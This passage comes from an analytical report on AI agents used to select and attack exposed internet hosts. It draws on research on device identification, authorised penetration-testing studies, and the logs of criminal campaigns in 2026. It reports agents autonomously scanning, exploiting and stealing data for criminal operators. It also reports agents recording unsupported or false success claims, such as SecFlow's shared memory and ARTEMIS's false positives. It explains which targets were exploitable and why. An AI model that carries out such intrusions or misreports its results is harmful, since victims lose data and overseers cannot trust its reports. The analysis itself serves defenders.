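Rare manufacturers, those with few training examples, remain harder to identify and make up about half of each dataset. For these, the newer method, ValQID, reached a macro F1 of 66% on the DevTag dataset and 92% on the BLMProbe dataset, compared with about 36% and 53% for the BLMProbe method. ValQID beat BLMProbe on 22 of the 36 rare manufacturers in the DevTag dataset and 25 of the 37 in the BLMProbe dataset, but brought no gain on the rest.

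The language model was only part of the reason for ValQID's success. When Yang and colleagues removed its questions, the macro F1 for naming both manufacturer and type on the DevTag set fell from 76% to 39%. When they kept the questions but removed the part that learns from patterns of characters, along with some related corrections, it fell to 35%. These results suggest that a system that understands what a page is for still needs to match the page's exact text.

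ValQID also chooses from a fixed list of manufacturers, 80 in one dataset and 67 in the other, and even the rare ones appeared in its training data. It cannot name a manufacturer that isn't on the list, and signatures fail completely in the same situation. A model that writes its answer freely can attempt to name one.

In *What's on My Network?*, Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) tested a model of that kind on a dataset with many more rare manufacturers. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama to name the manufacturers of household devices, using data volunteered from more than 6,000 homes. It was right for 98.69% of devices, but its average accuracy was 90.73% when each of the 2,015 manufacturers counted equally, because it did worse on the rare ones. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, labeled the dataset, after the researchers had checked it against experts on a sample.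 The scores therefore largely measure agreement between two models.

For comparison, Mahmood and colleagues tested Fingerbank, a commercial service that matches fixed patterns, on 245 devices labelled by experts, and it identified 28.69% of them. The trained model was tested on a different set of devices, so the two results are not directly comparable. The data also came from inside home networks and included information that an internet scan doesn't collect, such as the websites a device contacts, so a model with only the scan record would have less information to use.

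Chen and colleagues used data closer to what a scan database holds, including page contents, headers, certificates and ports. They trained another small Llama model to recognise device types and tested it on 380,000 real systems, where it reached an F1 of 95.91%. This F1 is weighted by the number of examples of each type, so the model could do badly on rare types without lowering the score much, although they describe its performance on rare devices as stable. Some labels came from existing scan platforms, so the model may have learned those platforms' mistakes.

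Even a model that has learned to recognise a rare product can return mostly false matches, because so few hosts run it. Suppose a controller runs on only 12 of a million hosts, and a model recognises all 12 but also mislabels one in 10,000 of the other hosts as the controller. That adds about 100 false matches, so only 12 of the 112 results are correct, a precision of 11%, and an agent looking for the controller would have to check nearly all of them. If the product ran on 100,000 of the million hosts and the model recognised them all, the same error rate would add 90 false matches, and precision would be 99.9%.

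### Errors that look like results

If a database rejects an invalid search, the agent can read the error and try again. An empty result is more dangerous because it can mean either that no such systems are exposed or that the model put the right value in the wrong field. An education authority whose agent mistakes the second case for the first will believe that its controllers are safe when they may be exposed.

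Searches can also match many irrelevant hosts. In ZoomEye, a word entered without a field matches anywhere in the record, including page text, headers, certificates and the banners of other services. A search for a product's name may therefore return shops that sell it and forums where its owners discuss it. An agent that reads only the total number of results can't tell that many of them are irrelevant.

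Lookalike products are harder to spot because the evidence fits more than one answer. Companies sell each other's devices under new names and build different devices from the same components. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier system, IoTXray, that combines several sources to trace rebranded devices back to their original manufacturers. In the home data, Mahmood and colleagues found that a device's hardware address often identified the maker of a chip, such as Espressif, whose chips are in many unrelated products. An attacker might not care which of two brands a host is, since brands that run the same software may share a flaw, but a defender who needs a fix has to know which company to contact.

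Version numbers are the weakest part of this process, even though they largely determine whether a known flaw is present. Yang and colleagues tested identification of manufacturer and device type, Mahmood and colleagues tested manufacturer, and Chen and colleagues tested device type, so a system could score 99% on any of these tests without identifying a version. Many login pages don't show one. If an agent has to fill in a "version" column, it may supply the latest release it knows of or guess from the copyright year at the foot of the page, and the guess will look the same as a number copied from a banner.

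One remedy is to make it easy for the model to give no answer. Each ValQID question includes an option for insufficient evidence. A defender can similarly require the agent to quote the text from which it took each version number, and to leave the entry blank if there is no such text. Other methods identify the version by comparing a device's web files with those of known releases, but confirming the match requires new requests to the host.

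Finally, agents can miscount what they have found. A scan database counts addresses or services, while the person asking usually wants to know about organisations. One server may offer services on several ports, and one organisation may use hundreds of addresses. The 320,102 services in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* therefore belong to a smaller, unknown number of owners. In the school example, the 700 controllers found by the first search all belong to one authority, so an agent would be wrong to report 700 exposed organisations. To count organisations, it would have to group the hosts by the names in their certificates or on their pages, but a heating controller may not have a name in either place.

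## How agents decide which hosts to pursue

After identifying the hosts on a list, an agent must decide which to pursue. This triage includes deciding which product to attack, how many hosts to contact and when to give up. Most reports of misuse give only the outcome of these choices, but one agent's log of a session on 7 May 2026 became available because the agent accidentally exposed its operator's files to the internet.

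### The operator and the exposed server

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files and published its findings on 30 July 2026, according to IT Brew. The files included tool settings, command histories, target lists and AI session logs.

The operator speaks Chinese, works from Zhuhai in southern China and uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. They also run an automated news feed that collects announcements of serious flaws from 17 sources and uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. For attacks, they sent commands over the messaging app Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that ran on DeepSeek's model. A tool server let the agent search FOFA and translated ordinary language into FOFA queries. The leak began when the agent, following a Telegram command, started a file server in the operator's home folder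 instead of an isolated one.

The operator also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

Unit 42 recovered the session's initial task but no later instructions. The agent therefore seems to have made its subsequent decisions on its own, although a lost message from the operator could have influenced it.

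### Why the agent gave up on Langflow

The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications, which had a recently announced flaw that lets outsiders run their own code on a server. It downloaded a published attack, found 84 Langflow servers in FOFA and scanned them. Unit 42 lists one server with a vulnerable version. The attack failed there because it needed either automatic login or the public identifier of a workflow, and the server offered neither. In its log, the agent noted three servers with this problem, described the number of installations as small, estimated the number of exploitable ones as "probably 0", and proposed searching for flaws that affect more machines.

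The figure of 84 was probably far too low. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* counted 1,156 exposed Langflow servers in May 2025, and The Stack reported a Censys figure of 7,000 in June 2026. The agent had searched by page title, which misses servers whose stored records lack the expected title. It may also have searched only in China, where it later looked for n8n servers. Either way, it treated the number of search results as the size of the product's user base.

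The agent also had little evidence for its estimate that none of the servers was exploitable. Three failures are weak evidence about 81 other servers, and The Stack quotes a security executive who points out that Langflow comes with login disabled by default. Other attackers had already used the same flaw. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw the first attempts within 20 hours of the flaw's announcement on 17 March, before anyone had published attack code, and the attackers took keys from some servers. The agent arrived 51 days after the announcement, and some owners had presumably upgraded by then.

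VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, has recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its Langflow decoys through three other weaknesses. These attacks show that other attackers considered Langflow worth attacking. They don't show how many real servers are exploitable, because decoys are designed to be broken into.

### How it chose n8n

The agent next used FOFA to compare the number of installations in ten product families. It then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for published attacks on flaws from 2026, and sorted the results by stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. It assessed the flaws by severity, number of affected installations and how easy they looked to exploit.

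The agent picked n8n, an automation tool and the most common product in Censys's count of exposed AI software. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and the attack code had 258 stars. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the flaw widely. But defenders and curious programmers also give stars, so the number measures interest in the code and is weak evidence of how often the attack works.

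FOFA listed 647,017 n8n instances worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. Other counts were much lower. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Shadowserver found more than 230,000 instances soon after the flaw became public, over 105,000 of them vulnerable, and its estimate of vulnerable instances later fell to about 59,500. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026) found about 70,000 instances on Shodan. Censys reported 26,512 exposed hosts, but the search it published with that figure covered only versions older than the fix, so this is probably a count of vulnerable hosts.

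Old entries could account for much of the gap between FOFA's count and Censys's. In their 2024 comparison, Censys staff found that only 20% of the FOFA services they checked were still accurate. If the same share applied to n8n, about 129,000 of FOFA's 647,017 entries would be current, close to the 113,926 hosts Censys reported in July 2026.

On the agent's figures, n8n was about 7,700 times as common as Langflow. With 7,000 Langflow servers and between 70,000 and 230,000 n8n servers, the ratio would be between 10 and 33. The agent would probably still have preferred n8n, but the choice would have been much closer, and other factors could have reversed it. What matters to an attacker is the number of exploitable hosts:

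exploitable hosts = listed hosts × share still online × share vulnerable × share with the necessary configuration

A product with fewer hosts in a scan database can have more exploitable ones. Suppose the database lists 600,000 hosts for a popular product. If 20% are online, 30% of those are vulnerable and 0.1% of the vulnerable hosts have the configuration the attack requires, 36 are exploitable. Suppose it also lists 7,000 hosts for a rarer product. If 80% are online, 30% of those are vulnerable and 10% of the vulnerable hosts have the required configuration, 168 are exploitable, more than four times as many.

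When the agent chose n8n, it had a figure for only one of these factors, the number of listed hosts. It had just abandoned Langflow because of a configuration requirement, yet it didn't work out what n8n's requirement meant until it had started probing servers. It then reread the attack code and noted that the attack needed a form anyone could use without logging in.

### The arithmetic of the sample

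The agent limited itself to China and then to a small sample of the Chinese entries.

| Step | Hosts | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| n8n entries in FOFA, worldwide | 647,017 | |
| Entries in China | 25,209 | 3.9% |
| Addresses sampled | about 100 | 0.4% |
| Addresses probed for a version | about 40 | 40% |
| Versions the agent considered vulnerable | 3 | 7.5% |
| Servers compromised | 0 | 0% |

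Three in 40 is 7.5%, which would be about 1,900 of all 25,209 Chinese entries. Even if the 40 addresses were a random sample, this estimate would be rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 20%, or about 400 to 5,100 servers. But the sample was not random. Unit 42 does not explain how the agent picked the addresses, and if it took the first results from a database, the sample would depend on how the database orders its results.

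Most of the 40 addresses did not answer, so 7.5% is also a poor estimate of how many working n8n servers are vulnerable. If FOFA's 2024 accuracy applied here, about eight of the 40 would have been live, and the three vulnerable servers would be 38% of those. An attacker estimating how much effort a list will take needs the lower figure, because dead addresses take time too, while the higher figure is the one to use for estimating how many owners have failed to upgrade.

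The agent had found versions 1.18.0, 1.108.2 and 1.117.3, but 1.18.0 probably predates the flaw that the attack starts with. According to n8n (2026) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), the flaw affects versions from 1.65 onward and was fixed in 1.121.0. Unless 1.18.0 is Unit 42's typo for 1.118.0, which would be in the affected range, the attack could have worked on only two of the 40 addresses, or 5%.

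The lack of any successful break-in is even weaker evidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all three fail is (1 − p)³. This stays at 5% or more until p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. A method that works on six servers in ten would still fail on all three about 6% of the time. With only two suitable servers, the threshold rises to about 78%.

The agent then scanned more than 50 other Chinese targets and found no publicly accessible form on any of them. If these had been exactly 50 random entries, the same calculation would put the exploitable share below 5.8%, which still allows for up to about 1,470 exploitable servers among the 25,209. The recovered log ends after these scans, so the agent may have continued.

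Unit 42 believes the agent probably kept the sample small to save computing costs. But an ordinary program could have checked the version numbers at all 25,209 addresses, leaving the model to deal with the unusual responses. Unit 42 also writes that the system did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. This is hard to believe for a sample of 40 addresses, since even 200 hours would amount to five hours per address. The agent saved some human work by comparing products and reading attack code, but probably closer to a day's worth.

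### Why configuration defeated the agent

The published n8n attack combines two flaws described in Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026). The first lets an outsider read files from the server, which can reveal enough to pose as an administrator. The second lets a logged-in user run commands, so an attacker without an account cannot use it until the first has worked.

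The first flaw works only through a web form that the server's owner has built. n8n describes the affected servers as those with an active workflow that starts with a form and ends by returning a file. King adds that the form must be open to visitors who have not logged in, and that the attacker needs a way to retrieve the stolen file. A default installation doesn't meet these conditions. Rapid7 limits the flaw to forms that accept uploaded files, but King does not, so an agent that looked only for upload forms might have missed a few vulnerable ones.

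One of the agent's three candidates had three forms, all of which required a login, so the server was not exploitable even though its version number marked it as vulnerable. An ordinary version banner would not have revealed this. The maximum severity score didn't help either, because such scores measure how bad a successful attack would be and how hard it is in principle, not how many owners have set up their servers in the way the attack requires.

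### What the same operator achieved by hand

In other campaigns, the operator searched FOFA, wrote scanning programs and launched the attacks themselves. These campaigns produced all the confirmed damage. The operator took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a device that handles remote logins, and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a notebook program for data analysis. They also attacked nine web servers and three remote-access systems, but Unit 42 did not confirm any break-ins there.

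Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets across the manual and autonomous campaigns, of which 14, or about 3%, were confirmed successes. The number of successes may be higher, because the operator deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets.

These campaigns don't show that a person chooses targets better than an agent does, because the operator and the agent attacked different products through different flaws. If the Citrix and Marimo flaws worked on more ordinary configurations than the n8n flaw did, the agent might have succeeded with them too. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may also have helped with the manual work. It had access to the folders where the operator developed attacks, and Unit 42 matched those folders to the successful campaigns but recovered no Codex logs.

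The operator was more persistent than the agent. Over several days, the operator attacked a government body in Malaysia, adjusting the attack and returning through other addresses to hide their location. The agent gave up on Langflow after a few failures. Moving on was reasonable because it wasn't pursuing a particular victim, but failures on a few servers were too little evidence to rule out the whole product.

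### How narrow was the margin?

Unit 42 concluded that autonomous attacks of this kind are viable and that "the margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker configurations would have been exploitable. The evidence on n8n suggests that such targets were rare. When the flaw became public, King's company, Horizon3.ai, examined its customers' systems and found none that were exploitable, even among those running vulnerable versions. Of the roughly 70,000 n8n instances on Shodan, only 76, or about one in 920, showed the chatbot component that offers one way to get a stolen file back. The agent probed about 40 addresses.

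The exploitable share may be higher than 0.1%, because files can leak in other ways. King also does not say how many customer systems the company examined, and organisations that pay for security testing are probably more careful than average. But the attack still depended on the owner having built something unusual, so the servers would not normally have been open to the agent.

The claim fits Langflow better, because its default setting favoured the attacker, others had already broken in through the same flaw, and the agent had probably seen only a small part of its exposed servers. A fuller list and a few more attempts might have been enough.

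The agent failed mainly because it chose its targets badly. King had published the n8n flaw's requirements four months before the session, and an agent that read them before choosing a product would have had good reason to pick another. That check is easy to add, so defenders shouldn't expect later agents to keep making the same mistake.

### Testing a weakness or ruling it out

Authorised demonstrations show more clearly how agents choose among hosts, because researchers can compare the agents' choices with the systems that were actually present. In the demonstrations described here, the researchers gave the agents a network, or the agents took their targets from lists that the owners had published. None started from a scan database.

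Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested two agents on a 46-host network built for a Singaporean cyber defence exercise. Cochise is designed for attacking networks, and OpenHands is a general coding agent. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs lasting between 2 and 5.5 hours. They found hosts, services and possible weaknesses without trouble, but neither moved from one compromised machine to another.

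Cochise never broke into a machine. It rejected possible attacks without trying them, because the version numbers didn't seem to match. In every run, it spent its time on minor weaknesses in one web server while other hosts offered better chances. OpenHands broke into a machine in every run but then searched only one internal network for further targets. Tung and colleagues write that skilled testers would have tried the doubtful attacks quickly and looked more widely before settling on a host. This is their judgement, as no human testers attempted the same task under the same conditions.

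Cochise and the agent in the Unit 42 session both ruled out targets on little evidence. Trusting version numbers can lead an agent to waste effort on hosts that don't have the flaw, as with Shodan's banner-based labels, or to discard an exploitable host.

The planning system that Tung and colleagues built next has full access to the exercise network and ranks published attack code before testing it. A language model rates each item from 1 to 4 on simplicity and on documentation, and the system multiplies the two scores. It then tries each attack separately on the real host. To confirm a success, it checks that the attack has created a particular file rather than relying on the model's report.

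### Agents and professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison with people. Ten professionals and several agents each received a student-level account and the address ranges of a university computer science department with about 8,000 hosts. Seven of the 12 ranges were public, and participants reached the other five through a private connection.

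Lin and colleagues also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS. A supervisor model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate module checks each finding by trying to reproduce it. They ran one version on GPT-5 and another on a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The professionals worked for up to ten hours each. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten.

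Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how difficult it was to find and exploit. A participant who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it lost some of the points for difficulty.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 (97%) | 25.4 to 111.4 each |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | 95.2 |
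| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 (57%) | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 (80%) | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. The GPT-5 version beat five. Of three other agent systems, two refused the task and one stalled during reconnaissance, so none found anything. All the agents used models from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

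The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 submissions between them, of which six were false (27%) and one was a duplicate. The professionals made 71, of which one was false (about 1%) and one was a duplicate. ARTEMIS had the higher false-positive rate even though it tried to reproduce every finding before submitting it. In one case, it reported that a default password had worked because the server had returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

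When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS's supervisor immediately assigned another model to investigate it while the rest of the work continued. Up to eight of these models ran at the same time, with an average of about three. One of the best professionals noted a directory server that deserved a closer look but never returned to it, whereas ARTEMIS attacked the same kind of server as soon as it found one.

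Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a modern Dell management system, which lets administrators control a server remotely. None of them pursued an older model on the same network with the same weakness, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into the older one from the command line. This is a single case, but it supports the idea that agents could reach systems that human attackers ignore.

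ARTEMIS missed things for the opposite reason. Eight of the professionals found a device that gave them control of a Windows computer through a graphical page. ARTEMIS struggled to use the page, looked up known flaws in the product, reported minor misconfigurations and moved on.

Lin and colleagues then asked the GPT-5 version to look for four weaknesses it had missed, with hints ranging from detailed descriptions to only the host's name. It found each weakness at least once. Given only the host's name, it found one of the four and reported less serious problems in the other three cases. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising which weakness mattered than carrying out an attack. They tried each combination of weakness and hint only once, so the results are tentative.

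The conditions also favoured everyone who took part, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is much less than the one or two weeks most such tests last. The scoring also rewarded technically difficult findings, whereas a criminal would usually prefer easy ones.

### XBOW's ranking of bug-bounty targets

Lin and colleagues chose the network for their participants, whereas testers in a bug-bounty programme have to decide where to look. In these programmes, a company lists the systems that outsiders may test and often pays for the flaws they report. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes how the company's automated tester, also called XBOW, chose among the hundreds of thousands of possible targets on HackerOne, a platform that hosts many of these programmes.

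XBOW used language models and staff to turn the programmes' rules into a list of permitted domains, then added subdomains. The rules were hard to interpret, and one programme that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. A scoring system then ranked the targets based on each site's appearance and technologies, whether it had a login form or a protective firewall, how it handled redirects, and how many pages or functions the tester could reach. XBOW has not published the weights, so outsiders can't tell which of these signals predicted a real flaw.

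XBOW also removed near-copies when ranking sites. Large companies often run many versions of one website for testing, and a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. XBOW reduced each page to a short code, calculated so that similar pages get similar codes, and compared screenshots in much the same way. It could then test one site from each group of near-copies, which saves far more effort than testing a small sample of everything.

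XBOW describes its tester as needing "no human input", but CyberScoop pointed out that people had helped to prepare the rules and that the company had built a separate system to prioritise targets. XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before submitting it, as HackerOne requires. People and conventional software therefore made many of the decisions about where to look and what to report.

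XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and reached first place on HackerOne's US ranking. Its own figures show that programme owners had accepted 49% of the 886 reports they had decided on, which contradicts XBOW's statement that they confirmed every submission. Owners had resolved 130 reports and accepted another 303 as genuine. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative, which usually means that no action is needed, and 36 as not applicable. Another 158 were awaiting a decision.

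Most of the remaining reports may have been correct. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that someone else reported first, and many of the informative reports concerned types of flaw that a programme had excluded. But these figures do not give the tester's false-positive rate, because XBOW has not published how many reports its staff rejected beforehand.

NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits XBOW's success to fixed checks that confirm each finding without a language model. To confirm that a website would run an attacker's script, for example, XBOW opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script runs. The company behind XBOW, however, says that some of its checks use a language model.

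Over 90 days, programme owners rated 54 of XBOW's findings critical and 242 high, together about a third of the 885 they rated. These results don't fit well with the view in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that automated testers widen coverage while serious findings still come from people.

An attacker would want to rank the same hosts differently, because each similar site that belongs to a different organisation is another possible victim. A bounty hunter gains little from reporting one flaw many times, so XBOW had good reason to group similar sites and move on. XBOW found a previously unknown flaw in GlobalProtect, remote-access software made by Palo Alto Networks, that affected more than 2,000 hosts. A criminal who knew about the flaw could have looked for those hosts in a scan database and attacked each one.

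## Campaigns against thousands of weakly protected systems

Attackers broke into machines in bulk long before they had language models. In 2016 the Mirai malware, which used no AI, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers by trying a short list of factory passwords. A scanner such as ZMap can find the hosts for such a campaign, and free tools such as Nuclei send each one prepared checks for known flaws. If a host responds in a way the program's author did not foresee, the program usually records a failure and moves on to the next host.

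In several 2026 campaigns, AI helped operators work through many hosts. Amazon, Cisco, Trend Micro, Hunt.io and Acronis studied servers that attackers had left open to the internet. These servers held scripts, target lists and results, so researchers could also see work done by ordinary software without a model, which an AI company's records would not include. But the evidence comes from careless operators, and more careful ones may work differently.

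### More than 600 firewalls

FortiGate devices are firewalls made by Fortinet. They sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and often handle staff's remote logins. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking operator broke into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The operator was probably one person or a small group, and probably wanted money.

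The operator's tools scanned four ports for the devices' management pages and then tried commonly reused passwords. The passwords were enough to get in because the devices did not require a second proof of identity. AWS saw no attack on a flaw in the FortiGate software. AWS also doesn't mention a scan database, and the operator could have managed without one because ZMap, with enough bandwidth, can scan four ports across all of IPv4 in 18 minutes.

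AWS found no preference for any industry. The breached devices all had a reachable page and a weak password. Some were on neighbouring addresses or used the same unusual port, which suggests that they belonged to one large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. The number of organisations affected is therefore probably well below 600, the number of devices breached. AWS does not say how many pages the operator tried, so the success rate is unknown.

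The operator used models from at least two commercial providers, mainly to write software, including scripts that coordinated the scanning and scripts that decrypted passwords from the devices' configuration files. Those files also describe the network behind each firewall. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the operator used a model to examine individual devices before breaking in or to choose which ones to attack.

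Even so, the scripts could have saved a lot of work. If a person needs half an hour to extract the useful passwords from one configuration file, 600 files would take 300 hours, or nearly eight hours a day for the 39 days of the campaign. A script can do it in minutes. A good programmer could have written one without AI, but AWS rates this operator's skills as low to medium. The code showed signs of unedited model output, such as comments that only repeated the name of a function, and it failed on unusual input.

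Once inside a network, the operator ran another program that a model had helped to write. It read the firewall's routing tables to find further networks, sorted them by size, scanned them with open-source tools and produced a prioritised list of targets. Ordinary code did this ranking. The models influenced the attack plans more directly, and these included expected success rates, time estimates and an order of tasks. In one case, the operator gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and working passwords, and asked how to reach systems that the existing tools could not.

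The operator took complete password databases from several organisations and tried to get into their backup servers, which may have been preparation for ransomware. Most attacks beyond the simplest automated ones failed. Some owners had patched the software or closed the ports the attacks needed, and some flaws didn't affect the versions in use. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the operator could not adapt them when a system differed from the plan. In the notes on one victim, the operator described the most important systems as well protected. When attacks on a network failed, the operator moved on to an easier one.

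AWS concludes that AI let the operator reach a scale that would once have required a larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the amount of software and the work inside victims' networks, but less convincing for the 600 logins, since Mirai had broken into far more devices using only a password list.

### UAT-10147 and its list of 170,000 web addresses

In early 2026 Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, discovered a Chinese-speaking criminal group that it calls UAT-10147. The group breaks into web servers to steal data and commit search-engine fraud, in which a hacked site helps push other sites up the search results. Talos found a text file on the group's server with about 170,000 web addresses.

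Talos does not explain where the addresses came from, and nothing in its account shows that a model collected or ranked them. The group had split the file into 17 parts of about 10,000 addresses each, apparently because scanning the whole list at once was too slow. Splitting a file this way takes a simple command. To break in, the group relied heavily on published flaws and on Metasploit, an attack toolkit that dates from 2003.

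The evidence that AI worked on individual hosts is much more limited. The group installed PentestGPT, an open-source penetration testing agent, and used it to scan web servers and run published attacks. Talos describes one successful break-in to a website with this agent but does not say how many of the 170,000 addresses the agent tried. The group also installed DeepAudit, an AI tool that searches source code for flaws, but Talos did not see the group use any of its findings against a victim.

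AI contributed more to the development of one attack on Microsoft web servers. It wrote a nine-section guide and several scripts, and the group also used it to test whether the attack worked. The guide records what went wrong, including a method of confirming success that turned out to be useless. One script investigates why a server has refused to store a file, where a conventional scanner would normally stop. The guide also includes notes on an intrusion into a real organisation, with details of its servers.

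This attack requires a secret key that the web server uses to protect its data. According to the guide, a key taken from one site does not work for other sites on the same server, so the method does not work against most of the list unless the keys have leaked.

The length of the list also makes it unlikely that an agent gave each address this much attention. At ten minutes per address, one agent would need more than three years to get through all 170,000, and 17 agents working in parallel would need about ten weeks. A script that spends ten seconds on each address would finish in 20 days, or in 28 hours if the group ran the 17 parts in parallel. It would make sense to run the script first and use the agent only on hosts that respond in an interesting way, but Talos does not report whether the group did so.

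Talos describes the group as part of an emerging class of criminals who use AI agents to attack at scale. The files are good evidence that AI helped the group develop and repair an attack, but weaker evidence about scale. Talos lists affected servers in Brazil, Bolivia, China, Canada and Vietnam without giving a total or saying which break-ins involved AI.

### Three servers used against Japan

TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, published its analysis of three attackers' servers in October 2026. The company had no evidence that the same operator was behind them and did not know which AI models the operators used. The cases differ widely in how much of the work AI did, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

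The most automated of the servers ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing tool that had also been used in a campaign against FortiGate devices. It divided the work among 44 agents that handled tasks from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. The platform could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October, it tested at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

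Each organisation had a report in the same format, with an index of the evidence. TrendAI inferred from this that a structured process had produced them, since an operator's own notes would have been less regular. The Hacker News does not explain how the organisations got onto the list or how many of them the platform broke into. The figure of 44 is a poor measure of scale, because the agents had different tasks and many could have worked on the same organisation.

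In another case, a person led a 24-day campaign in August and September 2026, using a language model to speed up planning and tool development. The operator looked for servers that run AI models and automated AI tasks, hoping to obtain computing capacity cheaply. In one break-in, the operator got into a map data server that still had its default password, and from there stole land and business records, Windows passwords and email data. An ordinary script can try a default password, so the model probably helped mainly with the preparation.

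The remaining operator used AI the least of the three, only to develop tools and scripts, but was active the longest. From January to October 2026, this person or group ran at least six campaigns against exposed remote-access devices and WebLogic servers, which run business applications. The targets also included network equipment from Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. The operator got in through published flaws, management functions and passwords found in configuration files. Lists of WebLogic servers included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia. TrendAI describes the operator as experienced, with established habits of automation.

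Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), whose title means "Not only ARTEX", adds that attackers still get in through outdated exposed systems and configuration mistakes. TrendAI likewise wrote in English that the work "still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and that attackers can now try thousands of doors at once. The cases support the claim about unlocked doors well, but they are weaker support for the claim about thousands, since the platform with 44 agents had tested only 19 identifiable organisations, although each could have had many exposed systems.

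ARTEX, the tool in Trend Micro's title, is an autonomous penetration-testing system. Investigators had already found it on servers used to attack Japanese companies. *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that investigators identified eight firms that had disclosed breaches. *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026) puts the number of Japanese companies attacked at about 20. The developer released ARTEX for study and research and later withdrew it, but modified versions continued to spread.

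By mid-November, a Japanese-led investigation had found around 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, most of them hosting tools such as ARTEX. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used these tools to search for weaknesses and steal configuration files. This is the broadest measure of such activity so far, but it doesn't show how many attackers or victims there were, because one operator can rent many servers and each server can attack any number of victims.

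### SecFlow and the order of attack

The operator's files from these campaigns contain little about a model comparing one possible attack with another. Files from a system called SecFlow contain more. The security company Hunt.io found them in five open directories and described them in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). SecFlow turned an operator's short objectives into tasks for specialised agents, which could run on Claude, Qwen or DeepSeek.

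The campaign covered six countries and nearly a dozen sectors. Targets included the historical archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, Indonesia's foreign ministry, and industrial machines in the Vietnamese city of Da Nang. Hunt.io does not explain how the operator compiled the target files. The political institutions are specific enough to suggest that a person chose them, while the industrial machines could have come from a scan.

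SecFlow's agents chose how to attack each target. They recorded which software it ran, which services were exposed and where it required a login, then ranked the possible ways in and followed written instructions for each type of weakness. A conventional scanner can also match its checks to a product it recognises, but it cannot easily combine clues from several pages and services to decide what to try first. The attacks still relied on conventional scripts, published attack code and leaked passwords. One of the eight known flaws they exploited, Shellshock, dates from 2014.

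Hunt.io confirmed three compromises. The most serious was at the government of Beijing's Fengtai District, where the operator ran commands on a server and took 822 account records, Windows passwords and some patient information. The operator also took data from an education company's AI platform and gained full control of the database behind a university's campus cards. Hunt.io does not say how many systems the agents tried.

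SecFlow's instructions required reproducible evidence before an agent could accept a finding, but an unsupported claim that one attack had succeeded entered the shared records, and later agents treated it as true. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but agents continued to receive tasks that assumed the attack had worked. A false match in a conventional scan usually wastes the time of whoever checks it, but because these agents shared a memory, one false claim led to dozens of further attempts. Fixed checks like XBOW's could have caught the claim earlier.

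### The targets that BOSSAI chose and skipped

The clearest example of agents selecting their own targets is BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents run by one person in Hualien City, Taiwan. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that the operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. The agents obtained data or access at about ten of them, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). If the operator targeted between 200 and 500 organisations, the success rate was about 2% to 5%.

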